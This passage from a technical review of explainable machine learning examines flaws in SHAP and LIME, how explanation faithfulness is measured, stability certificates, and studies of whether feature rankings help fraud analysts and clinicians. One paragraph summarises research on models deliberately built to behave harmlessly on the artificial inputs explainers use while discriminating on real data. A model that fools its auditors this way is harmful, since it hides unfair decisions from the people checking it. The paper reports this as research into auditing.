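| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

These figures give every possible function equal weight, and most of those functions look nothing like a trained model. The figures prove that the problem exists, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs in a credit model.

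In one example from the bottom row, the output is 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the other three guarantee an output of 0 whatever the value of x₁, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet x₁ has the largest score, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. The positive sign makes sense because an output of 1 requires x₁ to be 0, so learning that x₁ is 0 makes that output more likely. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that signs cannot fully explain the problem, since in 11.7% of functions an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

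One objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) took this position before the dispute began. It treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as equally valid standards, with Shapley values describing average importance around a case and minimal sufficient sets describing which features the model used for the case itself.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection by asking what the scores could mean without misleading people. It points out that an early paper on Shapley explanations said that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a score of zero. That phrase is ambiguous. In the two-feature example, x₂ has no influence when x₁ is 1 but a large influence when x₁ is 0, and the Shapley value averages over both situations. The calculation satisfies Shapley's conditions, but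 it will mislead a reader who takes "no influence" to refer to the particular case being explained.

The criticism therefore refutes a common reading of SHAP, much as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does. The stronger conclusion that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations follows only if relevance is the right standard, and relevance has weaknesses too. It classes each feature as relevant or irrelevant, with no degrees in between, and it considers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones.

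### Scores based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function with one that equals 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0 in the two-feature example. In the four-feature example, x₁ scores 0 and the other three features score ⅓ each.

For models that output a number, the user has to choose how large a change still counts as the same prediction. With a small tolerance, these scores can lose information that SHAP provides. In the credit model with weights of 0.8 for salary and 0.2 for deposits, fixing only one feature does not guarantee the output, so each scores ½, although salary has four times the weight.

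An earlier fix, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), replaces the model's output with a yes-or-no value for whether the prediction stays the same, and averages as before. This works for the two-feature example but cannot work in general, as the paper acknowledges, because the new model is itself a yes-or-no function. In the four-feature example, it only reverses the signs, and x₁ still ranks first. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also builds importance scores from sets that guarantee a prediction, but it rules out the Shapley value because the formula also requires sets that don't guarantee the prediction.

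Létoffé and colleagues compared feature rankings from their software, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on 11 datasets. They used a measure of overlap that puts most weight on the top ranks and equals 1 for identical lists. The average overlap was below 0.45 on eight datasets, so a user would often get a quite different list. It was at least 0.5 on two others and 0.84 on the remaining one, so their conclusion that the two rankings have essentially no correlation is too strong. The comparison does not show which list is more useful. In these tests, nuSHAP checked its guarantees only on a sample of rows, so a "guaranteed" prediction might still change on a row outside the sample.

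### LIME's answer depends on the size of the neighbourhood

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to LIME, because LIME lacks the efficiency property. But LIME's coefficients depend on the choice of neighbourhood, which Sarpong and Commey count among the assumptions users rarely see.

The model with the step at 0.2 shows how much this choice matters. Suppose LIME draws unlimited points from a normal distribution centred on the case, so that sampling noise plays no part, and fits a linear model to the outputs. (For simplicity, the features may take any value here, including values below 0 and above 1.) The coefficient of x₂ is always 1. The coefficient of x₁ depends on how many points fall below 0.2, which in turn depends on the standard deviation, s:

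$$b_1=\frac{4}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.6}{s}\right)$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and 0.6 is the distance from the case to the step.

| Standard deviation | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | R² | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | x₂ |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.65 | x₂ |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.31 | x₂ |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.37 | x₁ |
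| 0.6 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.52 | x₁ |

A narrow neighbourhood gives the right answer for small changes but misses the step. A wide one captures the step but represents it as a steady slope. Raising x₁ from 0.8 to 0.9 doesn't change the output, but the slope would lead a reader to expect an increase of 0.16.

R² can show that a straight line fits badly, but not which neighbourhood to use. In this example, it falls and then rises as the neighbourhood grows. A user who accepts any R² above 0.5 could rank x₂ first with a neighbourhood standard deviation of 0.2, or x₁ first with 0.6. OptiLIME, which selects the most stable acceptable fit, would tend to favour wide neighbourhoods, a poor choice for someone interested in small changes. The user should first decide how large a change matters, then set the neighbourhood to match and check the fit there.

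All these examples involve models that mislead by accident, but people can also build models deliberately to mislead SHAP and LIME.

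## How faithfulness is measured

An explanation can misdescribe a model by accident or because someone designed the model to mislead. Checking for either means running the model. Most faithfulness tests change part of an input, run the model again and compare the new output with what a reader would expect from the explanation.

### Three tests on one loan

The two-feature loan model outputs 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only income, 0.40 with only debt and 0.80 with both. The Shapley values are 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt.

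Infidelity measures how well the scores predict changes in the output. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019):

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here s is the model's output, x the input, φ the list of scores and I a random change subtracted from the input. The term φᵀI is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets hold the actual drop. Lower values are better.

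Each loan feature is coded as 1 if known and 0 if not. Removing income alone lowers the output by 0.40, and removing debt alone lowers it by 0.30. The Shapley values predict drops of 0.30 and 0.20, so when features are removed one at a time, each prediction is off by 0.10 and the infidelity, which is the mean squared error, is 0.01. Scores of 0.40 and 0.30 would have zero infidelity on the same test. But removing both features lowers the output by 0.50, which the Shapley values predict exactly, while the alternative scores predict 0.70. Which set of scores has lower infidelity therefore depends on how often the test removes both features at once.

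Yeh and colleagues also showed that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for its own distribution of changes to the input. KernelSHAP, for instance, removes groups of features and fits its scores to the resulting drops in the model's output, giving each group a particular weight. A benchmark that draws its changes in the same way will favour KernelSHAP, regardless of what the user wanted to know.

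Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a list of top features, R, and ignore the sizes of the scores. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed both in 2020 for models that classify text:

$$\text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The input $x^{R}$ contains only the listed features, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains all the others. A good list has a low sufficiency score, because the listed features alone give nearly the same output as the full input, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the output falls sharply when they are removed. A list containing only income scores 0.30 for sufficiency and 0.40 for comprehensiveness. A list containing only debt scores 0.40 and 0.30, so income does better on both tests.

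Neither test depends on the order of features within the list. Some criteria test order by removing the top feature, then the top two, then the top three, and averaging the drops.

### Inputs the model never saw

All these tests must replace the removed features with something, such as a zero, an average or a grey patch. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that such inputs are usually absent from the model's training data, so its output shows how it extrapolates rather than what the feature does. If greying out half the patches in a photograph changes the model's label, the missing patches may have been important, or the grey squares themselves may have caused the change. Removing random features for comparison, as the freight study did, helps only if both kinds of removal produce equally unusual inputs.

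People can also exploit this gap. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real rows but switched to a harmless rule whenever a row looked artificial. LIME and SHAP mostly run the model on artificial rows, so their explanations reflected the harmless rule. A removal test that uses the same kind of rows would confirm the false explanation.

One way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs is to retrain it on altered data. In ROAR, a 2019 benchmark, Sara Hooker and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every image, trained a new model on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. Many popular methods were no better than chance at picking out important pixels.

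Retraining, however, tests a different model from the one being explained. The credit model gives salary a weight of 0.8 and bank deposits 0.2, and the two have a correlation of 0.98. Replacing salary with its average raises this model's mean squared error from about 1.00 to 1.63. After retraining without salary, the error is only 1.01, because deposits carry almost the same information. Retraining shows that the lender could do without salary, but the deployed model depends on it heavily.

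Another repair is to fill the gap with plausible values. Sarpong and Commey describe methods that draw the missing values from their distribution given the rest of the input, or that use a generative model to fill in the missing part of an image. The results look realistic, but they depend on a second model that someone has to check. These methods also change what the test measures. A salary drawn to match an applicant's deposits will be close to the real one, so salary will again appear to matter little.

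Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs change the training instead. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns from text with words hidden at random, so a hidden word is a normal input for it. They call an explanation faithful if its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance and training has prepared the model for that intervention. This is probably the cleanest fix, but an auditor who receives a finished credit model cannot use it.

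### Three criteria, three winners

Faithfulness tests can disagree even when features are removed perfectly. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a four-feature model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output.

The model outputs 20 with all four features present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, for features 1 to 4 respectively. With only features 1 and 2 the output is 1, with only 2 and 3 it is 7, with only 3 and 4 it is 6, and with only 1 and 4 it is 5. The table compares three sets of scores, with infidelity measured by removing one feature at a time and the best result in each column in bold:

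| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The model is well behaved, since adding a feature never lowers its output. Features 3 and 4 are near-substitutes, so removing either one alone lowers the output by at most 2, but removing both lowers it by 19. They will therefore rank last in a test that removes single features and first in one that removes pairs.

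Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs the test uses (comparison), what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour (assessment), and how many assessments are combined into one number (aggregation). They rewrote eight published criteria in these terms. Infidelity, for example, averages squared errors, while faithfulness correlation reports the correlation between predicted and actual drops in the model's output. Doubling every feature's score leaves the correlation unchanged but can make the infidelity much worse.

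They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement whose details have to be filled in. A list of scores could mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to support the output, or that each score predicts the effect of changing its feature. The user has to choose a claim before testing it. Shanklin and colleagues work through such a choice for the reasons that lenders give refused applicants.

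This is persuasive for the criteria examined, because each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does, so the conflict can't be due to imprecise measurement. But a constructed example doesn't show how often the criteria conflict on real explanations. Tests can also disagree for reasons other than purpose, since a test can give a bad answer when the model responds unreliably to its altered inputs.

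### Tests against a known effect

A more basic test doesn't require choosing a claim. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether the explanations changed. Sarpong and Commey list two image methods that fail this test, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet. Both produce much the same pictures for a trained network and a random one, so the pictures can't be showing what the network learned. Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

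Researchers can learn more by changing something inside a model and measuring the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. At each layer, the model represents a text as a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, here one of 32,768 features. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or tone.

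Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and explained the probe with SHAP. They then strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its output for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They tested 116 features that had a nonzero weight in a linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews.

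Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.256 (about 7% of the variation in the ranks). In repeated tests on random sets of 20 features, no association was significant after correction for multiple testing. The correlation for direction, whether a feature pushes towards "wonderful" or "awful", was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero.

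The result for direction is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems. With a linear probe, a feature's global SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the explained reviews and in the background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so this difference is only sampling noise, and the sign of the score is close to random. The probe's raw weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. Local SHAP scores also did better on direction than the global averages.

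In the importance result, SHAP explained the probe, but the effects it was compared with came from GPT-2. SHAP scores are exact for a linear probe, so part of the mismatch must arise because the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. The experiment is a good reason for caution about explaining a probe to learn about a language model, but it does not show that SHAP misdescribed the probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found a source of error that could affect other studies. For individual reviews, local scores at first seemed far better than global ones at predicting the size of the effect of switching off a feature, with correlations of 0.414 for local scores and −0.269 for global ones. But many globally important features were inactive in a given review, and switching off an inactive feature has no effect. Among active features only, the correlations were 0.202 for local scores and 0.285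 for global ones, and the difference was no longer significant.

Finally, they edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. They measured how often local SHAP gave a higher score to a feature whose activation had changed than to one whose activation had not, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.792 when they added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. It was 0.520 when they deleted the only word that carried sentiment, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. SHAP may be much better at finding what is in an input than at showing what is missing from it.

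### When methods disagree

Most users have no measured effects to compare an explanation with, so they may run two explanation methods to see whether they agree, and often they don't. In a 2024 study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They had no standard way to resolve the conflicts and relied on rules of thumb.

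Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, marginal and conditional Shapley values differ for correlated features even when the software calculates both exactly. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods use the same value function, baseline and way of altering the input.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods that make similar assumptions can make the same mistake. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated their test with a small neural network as the probe and compared SHAP with two gradient-based methods. The three rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects in GPT-2.

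The choice of method can also change a conclusion about which model has stable explanations. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared heat maps from an early stage of training with maps from a late one, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table gives the overlap between the highlighted areas, where 1 means identical areas:

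| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both build heat maps from a network's gradients but weight the gradients differently. InceptionV3 looks most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 looks most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last under both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. Still, a manufacturer could choose the method that makes its product look more stable, and Elangovan and Ting recommend that regulatory submissions name the method used.

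Low overlap is not necessarily a fault. The networks were trained further between the two stages and became more accurate, so a faithful heat map might have had to change.

### Certifying the prediction instead of the ranking

Other work gives guarantees about the model's behaviour. Xue, Alur and Wong, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, treat an explanation as a set of features, such as the quarter of an image with the highest SHAP scores. They call it stable if adding more of the image never changes the predicted class. Unlike rank stability, this requires the prediction to stay the same, and the ranking is used only to choose the features.

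Ordinary explanations can fail badly. In one example, a network shown only the top quarter of a photograph was 96% confident that it showed a goldfish. When one more patch was visible, its top answer was an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with 55% confidence.

Their remedy, published in 2023, is to smooth the model. The software hides features at random, keeping each with probability λ, and averages the model's outputs over many such versions. Adding one feature to the explanation can then change a class's probability by at most λ, because the feature is visible in only that share of the versions and a probability can't change by more than 1. Adding r features changes it by at most λr. In the worst case, the leading class loses that much and the runner-up gains as much, so the prediction is safe as long as

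$$r\le\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda}$$

where g_A and g_B are the two highest class probabilities when the smoothed model has only the explanation to go on. With λ at 1/4 and a gap of 0.9, the limit is 1.8, so the guarantee covers any one added feature. Covering four would take a λ of 1/8 or less, even with the largest possible gap. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, and heavier smoothing makes that model less accurate, especially for the older network design ResNet50.

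The bound is also cautious. In attacks on the smoothed model, the prediction often survived the addition of up to half the image. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, therefore estimate how often the prediction survives. They add up to r random features many times and count the share of trials in which the prediction stays the same. The number of trials needed for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

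$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With both set to 5%, this takes 738 trials, however many features there are. It works on any model and doesn't require smoothing. If the prediction stays the same in all of 59 trials, the user can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such additions don't change it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying the earlier, absolute kind of stability, but it doesn't rule out a rare addition that changes the prediction.

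The average can also hide the effect of small additions. In the image experiments, each image has 196 patches, 49 of them in the explanation. Of all the ways to add up to two of the remaining 147, nearly 99% add exactly two, so the average barely reflects the effect of adding one. On image models, explanations from LIME and SHAP remained stable more often than those from gradient-based methods, and all did better than random selections. On a language model, the methods were hard to distinguish.

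A rank certificate establishes which features have the highest exact scores, not how the model behaves when it sees only those features. For example, a test might certify income and debt as a rejected applicant's top two features, but the model might still approve the applicant if it saw only those two. A behaviour certificate for the same pair establishes that the prediction from income and debt will hold when other features are added. It doesn't establish whether income outranks debt, and savings and age might earn the same certificate. Because a behaviour certificate applies to whatever set the software printed, two runs could give different lists that both pass.

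Behaviour certificates also have limitations. An explanation that lists every feature is trivially stable, so a certificate is of little use unless the list is short. The definition for small additions doesn't require the listed features to give the same prediction as the full input, so the user has to check this separately. The method also hides features by setting them to zero, so it certifies behaviour on the same artificial inputs that cause problems for removal tests.

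### Stable or unstable, faithful or unfaithful

An explanation can be both stable and faithful. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) studied models that predict student performance. The global SHAP ranking stayed the same across different partitions of the data, and disturbing highly ranked features affected the predictions. Other sensible rankings also passed the removal test, so the test does not show that SHAP's order is better than the others. The study did not test explanations for individual students.

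A method can easily be stable without being faithful. Caraker and colleagues note that giving every feature the same score is perfectly stable. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP scores computed with a K-means background varied less from run to run but were often further from the full-background scores.

Faithful explanations can be unstable because they change with the model's behaviour. Two retrained credit models may rely on salary and deposits in opposite proportions, and a faithful ranking then has to differ between them. Explanations can also differ between neighbouring inputs. In the model that adds 4 to its output when x₁ exceeds 0.2, the exact score of x₁ is 0.8 just above the step and −3.2 just below it. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticises tests that require similar inputs to get similar explanations, because a model may treat inputs differently even when they look alike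 to a person.

Alice's explanations were probably neither stable nor faithful. The score for her existing credit lines jumped about twentyfold in one run, although the model and her application had not changed, so the runs can't all describe what the model did.

Stability is evidence about faithfulness only when nothing but the explainer's sampling changes between runs. Large disagreements then show that some runs are wrong, though agreement shows only that noise is low. If the model or the input also changes, neither agreement nor disagreement is informative without a separate test of faithfulness. For example, a fixed order of two interchangeable features is perfectly stable but no better than a guess about any one retrained model.

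Yeh and colleagues showed that the right amount of smoothing can make an explanation both less sensitive to small changes in the input and more faithful to the model. Too much smoothing would hide real differences. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes measuring faithfulness and instability separately, then issuing one certificate that applies only under conditions where faithfulness stays above one limit and instability stays below another. This would rule out a stable but wrong explanation, but it could also reject a correct one for an applicant close to a point where the model's output jumps.

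## Whether people decide better with feature rankings

Even a certified and faithful ranking may have no effect on the fraud analyst or doctor who reads it. Researchers have tested whether people like the explanation, follow the model's advice more often, make more correct decisions, or catch more of the model's errors. One of these effects often occurs without the others, and only the last two are clear improvements.

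To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare decisions made with the model's prediction and explanation to decisions made with the prediction alone. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier SHAP study for omitting this comparison. In that study, five anaesthetists were better at spotting the risk of low blood oxygen with a model and its explanations than without either, but the prediction alone might have helped them just as much.

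### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared the decisions of three professional fraud analysts with and without explanations. The analysts reviewed online purchases for which a retailer's model gave uncertain predictions. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and then both with six top-ranked features from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. Their accuracy was 62.0% with the data alone and 51.0% with the data and score. Adding explanations brought it to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the gain over the data and score was not statistically significant.

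Half of the purchases in that sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the retailer's real review queue. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, the real fraud rate and 500 purchases per condition. They also let the analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. In two new conditions, the analysts saw fake explanations, which listed randomly chosen features in one condition and irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp, in the other.

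The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. A missed fraud cost 3.75 times as much as a wrongly blocked sale of the same value. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would lose more revenue than they did in any condition (about 13% if all purchases had the same value).

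| What the analysts saw besides the data | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Sure of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 12% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 24% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 27% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 33% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 36% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | similar to score alone |
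| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | similar to score alone |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations improved on it, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down significantly. Analysts were most often sure of their decisions with LIME and also lost the most revenue with it, although the difference in revenue could be due to chance.

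Jesus and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues, however, say this earlier study did find a significant gain from explanations, and they present their own conclusions as drastically different. Both studies found that explanations add nothing reliable to the score, though they disagree about whether the score itself helps.

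*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and 25 already knew about Shapley values. The cases came from five datasets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw a model's score either alone or with the top four features according to one of eight versions of the Shapley value. The versions differed in how they filled in unknown features. The order was random, and the analysis adjusted for the difficulty of each case and the participant's experience.

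None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. For the marginal version, which most SHAP software uses, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times those without an explanation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.09. For someone who is right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to an accuracy between 61% and 77% with one. The results are therefore consistent with standard SHAP explanations reducing accuracy considerably, but not with them increasing it much.

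### Clinicians

Doctors have done slightly better with explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight doctors to choose insulin doses for 40 cases. The doctors decided first without help, then with a model's suggested dose, and finally with the suggested dose and a list of the factors behind it. The list came from an extension of the Shapley value that also scores pairs of features. The researchers measured each doctor's error against the doses chosen by three specialists.

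In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used the same three stages with ten clinicians who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The explanations were similar training images with the matching areas highlighted. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a third study of this kind, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans using heat maps.

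| Participants and task | Outcome | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 doctors, insulin doses | Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 10 clinicians, fetal age | Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

None of the three gains from adding the explanation was statistically significant. All three were in the same direction, which suggests a small benefit, but participants always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. However, Nicolson and colleagues may have missed a small benefit, because their statistical test treated the same ten people at different stages as separate groups.

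People's responses to explanations also varied widely around the average. In the ultrasound study, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians as a group would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

Explanations have clearly helped people in at least one task, recognising deceptive texts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on this task and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. It recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply information they are not already using. The fraud analysts may have gained so little because the explanations gave them little new information. They could already see the transaction data, and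 Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signals as they did.

### Liking an explanation and following the advice

Health professionals generally prefer to see features ranked by their contribution to the predicted risk, according to *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of their views. In a survey in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a model's reading of heartbeats. The paper presents this as evidence of practical utility, but the cardiologists only rated the reports and did not use them to make diagnoses.

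People can like an explanation for reasons that have little to do with its quality. One clinician interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* approved of a SHAP chart because the top feature "matches what I would have guessed". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students said they trusted a simpler method more than SHAP, but much of the difference came from a preference for text over charts.

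Ratings are not consistent even within one group of users. In the study by Jesus and colleagues, the three fraud analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly. Its explanations hardly varied, and one feature appeared in 90% of them. In the later experiment, the same analysts rated the available information highest when it included LIME. Ratings rose during that experiment, so the order of the conditions may partly explain this result.

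In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Doctors who saw an AI's suggested doses prescribed fluid rates that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who didn't. When doctors also saw a list of important features, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour, so the list had no extra influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the AI's advice no more closely than the others.

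Nicolson and colleagues found a closer link between opinion and performance. The clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates had improved (correlation 0.74). That result comes from only ten people, who gave their opinions after finishing the task.

Other kinds of explanation do make people follow advice more. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians deciding on blood products before surgery accepted the AI's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP explanation or the result alone. Following advice more readily is an improvement only if the advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better diagnoses, but the study used only correct advice, so anything that made participants more compliant would also have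 made them more accurate.

### Catching the model's mistakes

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray as explanations.

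Jabbour and colleagues also built biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations were heat maps, which should have exposed the bias because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. A ranked list with "age" at the top might have been easier to question.

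Wrong advice does similar harm in other settings. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected incorrect advice about a skin problem. In another study they cite, on psychiatric medication, explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately bad recommendations.

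*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes an exception, a study of clinicians in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust generally matched the AI's competence, but three of those still reported problems such as over-reliance.

Developers have trouble finding faults too. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another interpretability tool, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some explained away results that should have made them question the data or the model. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on image models and found them ineffective for discovering spurious signals that users did not already suspect, especially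 inconspicuous ones such as a blurred background. The snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf pictures was much more obvious.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. People were more confident with explanations from each of the eight versions of the Shapley value than with no explanation, but the increase was statistically clear for only about half of the versions. Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy is a warning sign, but it does not show that people followed wrong scores more often, because the study does not report how often they accepted wrong scores with and without an explanation.

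### Would a more reliable ranking help?

None of these experiments varied a ranking's stability, marked part of it as certified, or showed users how uncertain it was. The fake explanations in the fraud study come closest to such a test. If people decide as well with six random features as with SHAP's top six, certifying SHAP's ranking would do little to improve their decisions.

The fraud study does not quite establish that. Each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 38% of them with SHAP and 30% with irrelevant features, a difference that could easily be chance but could also be real. The irrelevant features were also shown last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanation panel. But they did notice that something was wrong, and rated the information far lower than before.

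He and colleagues found that the quality of the explanations mattered. For ten cases, they secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors and their scores. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. However, their measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may mean only that doctors felt less confident when the explanation made no sense.

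The normal explanations in that study had a different weakness. He and colleagues had constrained them to agree with medical knowledge, which raised their overlap with the specialists' own reasons from 58.6% to 80.6%. If the model relied on something medically absurd, these constraints could hide it from the doctor, and the explanation would then not help the doctor catch the problem.

In the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, users also evidently did not become more cautious when the top-ranked feature was often wrong. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the Shapley values. For the marginal version, the network's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run in 80% of cases. The match was only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for a version that compares each case with similar cases that have a different outcome.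 These two less accurate versions raised confidence the most, increasing the odds of a higher rating by 58% and 55%. The versions also differ in what they measure, so the errors may not have caused the increase.

A direct test would use one model and one value function and randomly assign each case to one of five conditions:

- the prediction alone
- the ranking from a single short run
- the same ranking with its certified part marked and the rest shown as unresolved
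- the exact ranking
- a random list of features

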